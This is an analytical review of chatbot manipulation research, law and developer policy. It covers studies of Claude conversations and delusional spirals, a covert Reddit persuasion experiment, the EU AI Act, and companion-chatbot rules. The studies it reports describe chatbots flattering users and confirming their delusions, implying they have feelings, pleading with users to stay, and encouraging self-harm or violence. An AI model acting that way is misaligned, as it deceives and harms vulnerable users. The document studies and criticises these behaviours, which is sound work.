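The ratings in the last column suggest that the period over which a firm measures success could affect which replies its chatbot learns to give. Rewarding whatever prolongs the next few minutes should favour the needy reply over a neutral one, but rewarding renewals a month later might eliminate it, since people who read it were much more inclined to quit. (They were only imagining that they used the app, and lonely customers might react differently.) A firm that measures only the current conversation could therefore train a chatbot that is bad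 for both its customers and its business.

Many people close an app without saying goodbye, which also limits how often it can respond to a farewell with a plea to stay. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of recorded conversations on the companion app Flourish and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. But farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the people who say goodbye tend to be the ones who use the app most.

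### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations that users had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for "disempowerment" rather than manipulation as such. Disempowerment occurs when a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really her own, or acting against her own values.

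A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for this to happen. A language model read each conversation that passed an initial screening and rated the potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for false beliefs was severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. This was the most common kind of severe potential, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also found signs that 0.048% of conversations had actually distorted someone's beliefs, and that 0.018% had led someone to act against her values.

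The averages hide large differences between topics. About 40% of the conversations were about software, which offers little opportunity to distort anyone's values. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. That figure includes moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion, so it isn't comparable with 0.076%, but it is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. Even a very low rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

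In the conversations with at least moderate potential for false beliefs, users typically came with a suspicion or a hope, asked the chatbot to confirm it, and built on the answer. These conversations don't look much like a chatbot pushing an unwilling person. Excessive agreement was more common than invented facts. Some users thought that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and the chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Others had the chatbot write their messages to partners and relatives, sent them, and regretted it at once, with some saying "It wasn't me."

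Much of this isn't manipulation. If a man asks for a message to his former girlfriend and sends it unchanged, the chatbot has done what he asked, and his regret doesn't show that it manipulated him. Sharma and colleagues allow that a good doctor has the same potential for disempowerment, because her patient depends on her for treatment and for an understanding of his own illness. What matters is whether she uses that position in his interests. The reassurance about spies is more plausibly manipulation. If the chatbot agreed because agreement had earned good ratings, that would be another version of the training case, but we can't tell from the conversations alone why it agreed.

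#### What the ratings miss

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, for all three kinds, and to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, but that is partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify those cases.

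This supports an important assumption behind the worry about training on approval, that people who have been misled often don't know it. When they don't, their ratings can't reveal the problem. But the finding is only a correlation. We don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from people who don't.

A further experiment suggests that rewarding the replies people prefer doesn't always encourage disempowering ones. Developers often use raters' judgements to train a "preference model", which predicts which replies people will prefer and then serves as the reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to produce disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or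 less common. So a developer can use a reward that doesn't strongly encourage flattery, but it may not reduce the flattery that is already there.

#### How far to trust the rates

The rates depend on a language model's judgement. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of the truth in every case that wasn't severe. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered. Sharma and colleagues accept that their figures are imprecise, and think those for actual disempowerment are probably too low, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

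A more basic gap is that nobody knows what the rates would be without chatbots. A woman who asks whether her husband is a narcissist might otherwise ask her sister or an internet forum, and either could answer "yes" with just as little evidence. To show that Claude made its users' beliefs worse, we would need to compare those users with similar people who asked someone else or no one.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new models, but it was gradual. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

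### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Some users answered a public survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. One user had died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

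A language model checked each message for 28 features. It labeled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as implying that the chatbot had feelings or was conscious, and 37.5% as attributing great significance to the user or his ideas. One chatbot told a user that he had described the kind of thing that becomes worth billions. About half the users had developed their own scientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light.

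We can't tell from these users how common such experiences are. People who came to no harm had little reason to volunteer, and the researchers left out conversations that showed no signs of delusion, so all 19 users were bound to show them. We also can't tell what caused the delusions. For that, we would want to compare these users with people who talked to the same chatbots for just as long and stayed well. If 21% of the messages those people received also implied consciousness, such messages would look less dangerous.

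The same problem affects the finding most relevant to the sad plea. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. Declarations of love may keep people talking, but people who are in love also talk for longer, and users often expressed romantic interest first. In the three messages after a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. The researchers accounted for how far through a conversation each message came, but not for the difference between romantic conversations and other kinds, such as requests for recipes.

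Long conversations don't prove addiction, although some writers have used that word for relationships like these. A man who spends nine hours a day on a novel isn't addicted to it just because he keeps going. Better evidence would be that he had tried to stop and couldn't, or that he carried on even as he was losing his marriage and his job. Some of these users do seem to have lost a great deal. "Attachment" is a vaguer charge because it covers both harmful dependence and the ordinary affection that companion apps openly sell. It is more useful to ask whether a particular message took advantage of someone's affection.

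#### Messages about suicide and violence

The most alarming figures concern users in crisis. The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned sources of help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. In another 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about other people, and the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7%. According to the introduction and a chart, they encouraged it in a third, but another passage gives 17%. The 17% may be a slip, since it is nearly the same as the figure for discouragement. The messages came from at most 19 people, so one very troubled user could have greatly affected the percentages.

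Two of the researchers read every message that the language model had marked as suicidal or violent. They rejected 12 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 51 of the 133 marked as violent. Their review makes the totals for those two categories more reliable, but the rejections suggest caution about categories that were checked less thoroughly. The model's labels for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities matched people's labels barely more often than they would have by chance.

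Encouraging violence is wrong even when it isn't manipulation. One user wanted to kill an AI company's employees because he thought the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to. He had brought up revenge himself. We might object more to whatever had convinced him that his AI girlfriend was someone who could be killed. In nearly all the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was conscious, which is deception on Simon's account even if no one meant to deceive.

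These people may also not have been reasoning badly from the start. Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation by Kartik Chandra and others. According to its title, sycophantic chatbots can cause such spirals "Even in Ideal Bayesians", meaning people who adjust their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. If that is right, a chatbot can lead someone into a delusion by controlling the evidence they see, without interfering with how they reason. Definitions on which manipulation bypasses reason would exclude such cases.

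One participant excused his chatbot on grounds that several philosophers would recognise. If it had lied to him, he wrote, it was because "you didn't know you were lying". He stayed because he decided that a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight. It isn't enough to establish that the chatbot had no intentions, since he accepted something like that and it made him more loyal to the chatbot.

### Comments on Reddit

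These 19 people at least knew they were talking to a chatbot. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling its members. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For others, a model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Many members were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

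In an early draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. We can't learn much from this about what persuaded anyone, because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to a human or a machine, and an invented story of rape might be persuasive whoever wrote it.

The moral argument doesn't depend on the numbers. The experiment was closer to the employee case than to the instruction case, because the researchers said they had read each comment before posting it. They also argued that telling the members would have ruined the experiment. That is probably true, but it is a reason to look for a different experiment or for people willing to take part in one.

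Members of the forum had asked people to change their minds, so they couldn't object to persuasion itself. In Parmer's terms, the forum's conventions permit a determined attempt to win an argument, but not making up a rape or studying a stranger's old posts for ways to influence him. Gibert could account for the wrong without treating manipulation as a basic wrong, since the members had a right not to be misled and to decide whether to take part in research.

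A harder case would be a machine-written comment that contained only a good argument, with no invented past and no guesses about the reader. On the hidden-influence account, it might still be manipulation, because the reader doesn't know who is trying to influence her or why. If she later learned that a machine wrote it, she would have no reason to go back to her old opinion, because the argument would be as good as before, but she might still wish that someone had asked her permission first.

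## What the public judges and what rules forbid

Polls and statutes can show whether people and institutions already treat manipulation as separate from lying and harm, though they can't decide whether that reader has a real complaint. This evidence matters to the dispute between Parmer and Gibert because Parmer relies on people's habit of complaining about manipulation as such. But rules are imperfect evidence of moral opinion, because the law permits some acts that most people think are wrong, such as breaking a promise to have lunch with your mother, and forbids some harmless ones, such as parking in certain places where it would hurt nobody.

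### What ordinary people think

There is little evidence about what ordinary people call manipulation, and even less about whether they judge a chatbot differently from a person. Psychologists have done more work on the related question of how much people blame someone who did wrong because somebody else influenced him.

In experiments, people blamed a culprit less if somebody else had intended him to commit the act, but only if he did exactly what that person intended. They seemed to think the other person was controlling him. For example, if a worker steals copper pipe from a site after his foreman withholds his wages, this suggests people would blame him less if the foreman had intended that theft. In a separate series of experiments, manipulation reduced the responsibility people assigned to the culprit most when it bypassed his own mental states.

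If the same pattern held for the cancellation example, people would think the woman's decision was less her own in the instruction case, where the firm intended her to stay, than in the training case, where nobody intended it. That would suggest that intention matters to them, since the same sentence influenced her in both cases. But the experiments were about immoral acts, and keeping a subscription is not immoral. They also measured how people judge the person influenced, whereas we want to know how people judge whoever did the influencing.

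A few of the chatbot experiments provide indirect evidence. De Freitas and colleagues' participants rated some of an app's farewells as more manipulative than others, so people are willing to call software manipulative, though they may have had the company in mind. Smith and colleagues' participants thought less of a chatbot's advice after learning about its hidden aim and its tactics together, so we can't tell which of these bothered them. The anger on the Reddit forum is also hard to interpret because the experiment there involved more than secrecy.

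A vignette study could separate these things. Each participant would read one version of the cancellation example. The versions would differ in whether an employee or a chatbot sent the message, whether anyone meant it to keep the woman subscribed, and whether she knew why she was seeing it. Because "I'll be sad without you" is true from the employee and presumably false from the chatbot, the plea would have to change to something that could be true from either, such as "Many people miss their companion after they leave." Participants would then say separately whether anyone had manipulated, lied to, harmed or wronged her.

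Suppose 70 out of 100 people said the employee had wronged her, and only 20 of those 70 said he had lied to her or harmed her. The other 50 would see a wrong that they didn't trace to a lie or harm. Their answers would support Parmer, though Gibert could still ask whether the 50 were thinking of some other right, such as privacy.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. Regulators can fine a company that violates them up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission interprets the bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission explains that the banned practices contravene fundamental rights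 that EU law already protects. That explanation would suit Gibert, since it accounts for the wrong by appealing to other rights.

Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
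3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group of people, or is reasonably likely to.

#### Technique and purpose

The phrase "manipulative or deceptive" suggests that the legislators thought a technique could be manipulative without being deceptive. But the Act doesn't define "manipulative". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at systems that manipulate people without their noticing, which is the hidden-influence account. Recital 29, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist.

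The woman notices the plea, so on this reading the ban covers it only if it still deceives her or she can't resist it. That is a strange limit, because the ban would cover pressure that nobody could reasonably resist, which Kligman and Culver call coercion, but not an ordinary guilt trip, which is open and resistible.

The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but "or the effect" seems to make one unnecessary. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. This makes sense if "purposefully" refers to the technique's purpose rather than a person's. In the training case, the plea has what Klenk would call a function, even though nobody at the firm chose it. So the ban's first condition could cover that case as well as the instruction case. It probably doesn't cover the chance case, where the plea has an effect but no purpose.

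#### Distortion and harm

The second condition is harder to apply to guilt. A woman who stays because she believes the chatbot will miss her is making a badly informed decision. But if she knows it has no feelings and still stays out of guilt, she doesn't lack information. A court could say that guilt impaired her ability to *use* what she knew, but the condition's wording fits trickery better than pressure.

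The third condition looks impossible to prove for any one customer. But a regulator could show that the plea changes some decisions by comparing how many customers leave with and without it.

The fourth condition settles most cases. One extra month of a modest subscription isn't significant harm, so the ban permits the plea even in the instruction case, where the staff wrote down exactly what they wanted the model to do. It might not permit the plea if the woman were sinking into debt, or if the chatbot were gradually replacing her sister and everyone else she knew. Small losses might also add up. If a plea made five million people pay an extra €10 each, together they would lose €50 million, and Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups. But it isn't clear whether a group suffers significant harm when each member loses €10.

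The ban also permits the chatbot that frightened the widower into seeing a doctor, because it did him good. So the EU's verdicts on the plea and the warning are close to those of someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it does harm. But the law's structure doesn't quite fit that view. If the legislators had thought impairing people's decisions was just one way of harming them, they could have banned systems that cause significant harm and left out the first three conditions. Instead, they treated manipulation as separate from harm and banned it only when it is harmful.

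A practical defence of this is that fines of up to 7% of turnover are a severe penalty for a sad message, and other laws can deal with lesser cases. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, even if no harm results. But it covers only services that publish what their users post, so a private companion app may fall outside it.

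#### Vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Here, too, the objective or effect must be to distort behaviour materially, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. But the ban can apply even if the system uses no manipulative technique and impairs nobody's ability to make an informed decision. The legislators seem to have thought that taking advantage of certain people is objectionable in itself, even if the method would be acceptable with anyone else. We said the same about the firm that sent an identical plea to two customers, one of whom had just lost her mother.

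The list may not protect the bereaved customer, though. Grief isn't an age or a disability. It could be part of a "specific social situation", but recital 29's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, which are lasting positions in society rather than temporary hardships. Loneliness raises the same difficulty. In Mackenzie and colleagues' terms, the provision covers some situational vulnerabilities but leaves out others that a companion chatbot could detect unusually easily.

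Enforcement has so far done little to answer these questions, and there seems to be no well-known decision that applies either provision to a chatbot's emotional appeals. Until there is one, a firm that wants to know whether loneliness counts can rely only on the text, the guidelines and its lawyers' advice.

### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein wants the law to go further. In The Guardian's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), he points out that many countries already recognise a right not to be defrauded and even a right not to be deceived. He thinks people also need protection from companies, from airlines to broadband providers, that make money by exploiting cognitive biases. His proposal assumes that the existing rights don't cover all manipulation, as anyone who thinks manipulation is a separate wrong would expect.

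The scope of the right would depend on what Sunstein means by manipulation. The summary of his epilogue, *Preventing Theft* (Sunstein, 2025), describes some of the worst cases as trickery, meaning hidden influences that compromise people's ability to make reflective and deliberative choices. His examples include deepfakes and "sludge", his word for friction that companies put in people's way. The Next Big Idea Club's *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a summary of his book, gives the example of a service that is quick to join but takes an afternoon to leave.

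The woman can cancel with one tap, so the firm hasn't used sludge on her. The plea in the instruction case is trickery if it makes her believe in feelings that aren't there. The truthful employee who waits for her loneliest hour is harder to classify, because he hides only his timing. Janice's father, who openly made her feel guilty about Brazil, seems to have tricked nobody.

Sunstein's comparison with theft also bears on whether manipulation is a wrong of its own. If a manipulator is a kind of thief, he does wrong by taking what belongs to someone else. That sounds like the reductive view, on which manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right, in this case the right to one's money. This explains quite well the wrong done to a woman who pays for a month she wouldn't otherwise have bought, but not the wrong done to the widower, who lost nothing, unless the thing stolen was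 his chance to decide for himself. "Theft" would then be a metaphor for interfering with his autonomy.

Besides comparing manipulation to theft, Sunstein (2022) argues in *Manipulation As Theft* that Kantians and welfarists should both be ready to accept a moral right not to be manipulated, for different reasons. He treats whether to create a legal right as a separate question, which seems sensible. A person can have a moral right that she would never take to court, but if the right is legal, a broadband company needs to know in advance which emails it may send. Under a right against "trickery that prevents deliberation", the company would have to guess whether "We'd hate to lose you!" is allowed.

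Lawmakers could instead ban particular practices. A law could require that cancelling take no more steps than subscribing, and compliance would be easy to check. But the law would not prevent the plea, which can appear even on a page where cancelling takes one tap.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California and China have both written rules for the kind of product the woman uses. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, the operator must tell users that it isn't. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. Operators must do more for users they know are children, including reminding them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured because an operator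 broke these rules can sue.

None of these rules prevents the plea, because the woman is an adult, isn't suicidal and knows she is talking to software. The law covers some of the gravest harms and the first of Simon's four types of deception, in which someone mistakes a chatbot for a person.

The bill as first introduced went further and would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from encouraging increased engagement. That requirement could have applied to the training case without proof of intention, false belief or harm. It might also have applied to a language tutor who encourages a pupil to practise every day, so there was some reason to remove it. A narrower version might have forbidden only encouragement that users would reject if they knew why they were getting it.

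China's rules come closer to the cancellation example. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authorities wanted to address emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users, which they thought existing rules did not fully cover. Those are mostly harms, but exploitation is also a way of treating people, and the authorities listed it separately.

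According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, the rules cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style and sustain an emotional relationship with the user. They exempt ordinary customer service. This fits the relational explanation of the wrong, on which a firm that sells companionship takes on duties that a bank doesn't take on by running a help page. But the exemption could also give a firm a way round the rules. Suppose the companion says a polite goodbye, and a separate customer service program handles the cancellation and tells the woman how sad her companion will be. A regulator would have to decide whether that program still counts as ordinary customer service.

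Article 19, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit. This clearly applies to an app that ignores a goodbye and carries on talking. Whether it also applies to a plea to stay depends on what "convenient" means, since the exit button still works. If it also means free from guilt, the plea breaks the rule, but a sincere "take care of yourself" from a companion the user is fond of might break it too. Protecting users from persuasion as they leave requires another rule, because an easy exit only protects them from obstruction.

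### What developers tell their models

Laws deal with a firm after it has built something, but a developer can try to prevent the plea from appearing at all by writing rules for the model and using them in training. Anthropic does this with a document it calls a constitution. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company calls the document a crucial part of training its model Claude and admits that Claude may not always live up to it.

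#### Anthropic

Anthropic's constitution defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if she understood what was happening. It defines manipulation separately, as trying to influence someone through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It counts both as unethical and doesn't make the wrongness of either depend on harm. Of the rules discussed here, it comes closest to treating manipulation as a distinct wrong.

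Two familiar objections to the definition are that "illegitimate" is already a moral judgment and that the plea doesn't literally bypass the woman's reasoning. But the constitution also lists legitimate means, and this list is more useful than the definition. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations, make good arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is "accurate and relevant". It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The list is close to Noggle's 1996 account, and it rules out the plea because sympathy for software that can't be sad is misplaced.

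Anthropic adds a rule of thumb: it is a red flag for manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. This treats hidden influence as a warning sign and not as part of the definition, which seems right. The rule also covers the man with the journal, whom most definitions miss, because he wouldn't have wanted his friend to read it.

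In the instruction case, the firm would be an operator, Anthropic's term for a business that builds a product on Claude. Operators may have Claude play a companion "within the bounds of honesty", but may not have it manipulate users psychologically against their own interests, for example by exploiting their emotions or creating false urgency. So Claude should refuse to plead. This rule is much stricter than the EU's ban because it applies even when the user's loss is small.

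The constitution's general rule contains no exception for people's own good, so a firm couldn't justify the plea by saying that its customers are happier when they stay. The health chatbot that exaggerated the danger of a mole would also break the rule, because Anthropic forbids "selective emphasis" and other ways of creating a false impression. Claude shouldn't even tell white lies, such as saying that it loves a present.

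Role-play complicates this. Under the constitution, a statement isn't a lie if both sides know it isn't sincere. Suppose the woman had asked her companion to play a devoted boyfriend. "I'll be sad without you" would then be part of the role-play. But when she types that she is going to cancel, she is making a real decision about her money, and a companion that stays in character may be using the role-play to influence it. Anthropic expects Claude to break character when the role-play seems to be bad for the user.

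The constitution is less clear about the training case. Both of its definitions are about *trying* to influence someone, and a model that pleads because of its training may not be trying to do anything. Other passages don't depend on intent. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and to encourage reliance only where the person "would endorse on reflection". That resembles Tarsney's standard, and a chatbot trained to make conversations longer would fail it whether or not it had intentions. But the passage describes how Claude should behave, and if training produced the plea, the complaint would be against the people who chose the reward.

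We can't yet say how much difference the document makes, because the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied took place in December 2025, a month before Anthropic published it.

The constitution also doesn't absolutely forbid manipulation. Its short list of things Claude must never do includes helping to make biological weapons but not lying or manipulating, although Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an item on the list. In the terms used for Irving and the bomb, the constitution treats manipulation as roughly a pro tanto wrong that almost nothing outweighs.

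Different rules apply when a user wants to manipulate someone else. The man who asked a chatbot for a message that would get his sister to lend him money wanted help manipulating her. Anthropic judges such requests by the harm they could cause, not by its honesty rules. So the constitution treats manipulation as a wrong when Claude does it and mainly as a risk when Claude helps with it. These positions are consistent. Many of us would never guilt-trip our own sister but would help a friend word a slightly unfair letter to his landlord.

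#### OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for how its models behave. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and mentions psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as ways of doing so. In October 2025 it added guidance against language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model.

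The rule about agendas focuses on why the model is influencing someone. That suits a model that has acquired an aim of its own. It suits the instruction case less well, because the agenda there belongs to the firm. In the training case, it isn't obvious that there is an agenda, unless a tendency to prolong conversations counts as one. The guidance on emotional reliance fills part of this gap, since it is about how the language could affect the user. For example, "I'll be sad without you" could make a lonely person more reliant, regardless of who wanted that to happen.

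#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out capability levels at which a model could help to cause severe harm, and what the company will do when a model reaches one. The company calls its level for harmful manipulation exploratory. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in more expected harm "at severe scale" than in a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind will release such a model outside the company only after deciding that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

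The plea falls far below this threshold, as intended, since Google has other policies for smaller risks. But even a very large number of pleas would fit the framework badly, because it treats manipulation as misuse, where somebody uses the model to cause harm, and nobody does that in the training case. The framework's latest version adds lower levels to catch harm that is significant but not severe. These cover biological and similar weapons, and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation.

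The threshold also leaves out the "process harm" that the company's researchers counted in their experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the threshold as part of putting that research into practice. But the threshold depends on how far a model can change beliefs and behaviour and how much damage could follow, so a model that tried to manipulate every user and nearly always failed would stay below it.

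This makes sense as a way to prevent disasters, but it would be an odd account of what we owe each other. In judging the remaining risk, for instance, Google DeepMind will consider what other companies' models can already do, since one more manipulative model adds little danger if several are already available. Someone who cares only about the total amount of harm can accept that reasoning. But a firm that showed the woman a sad plea couldn't answer her complaint by pointing out that a rival's companion would have shown her one too.
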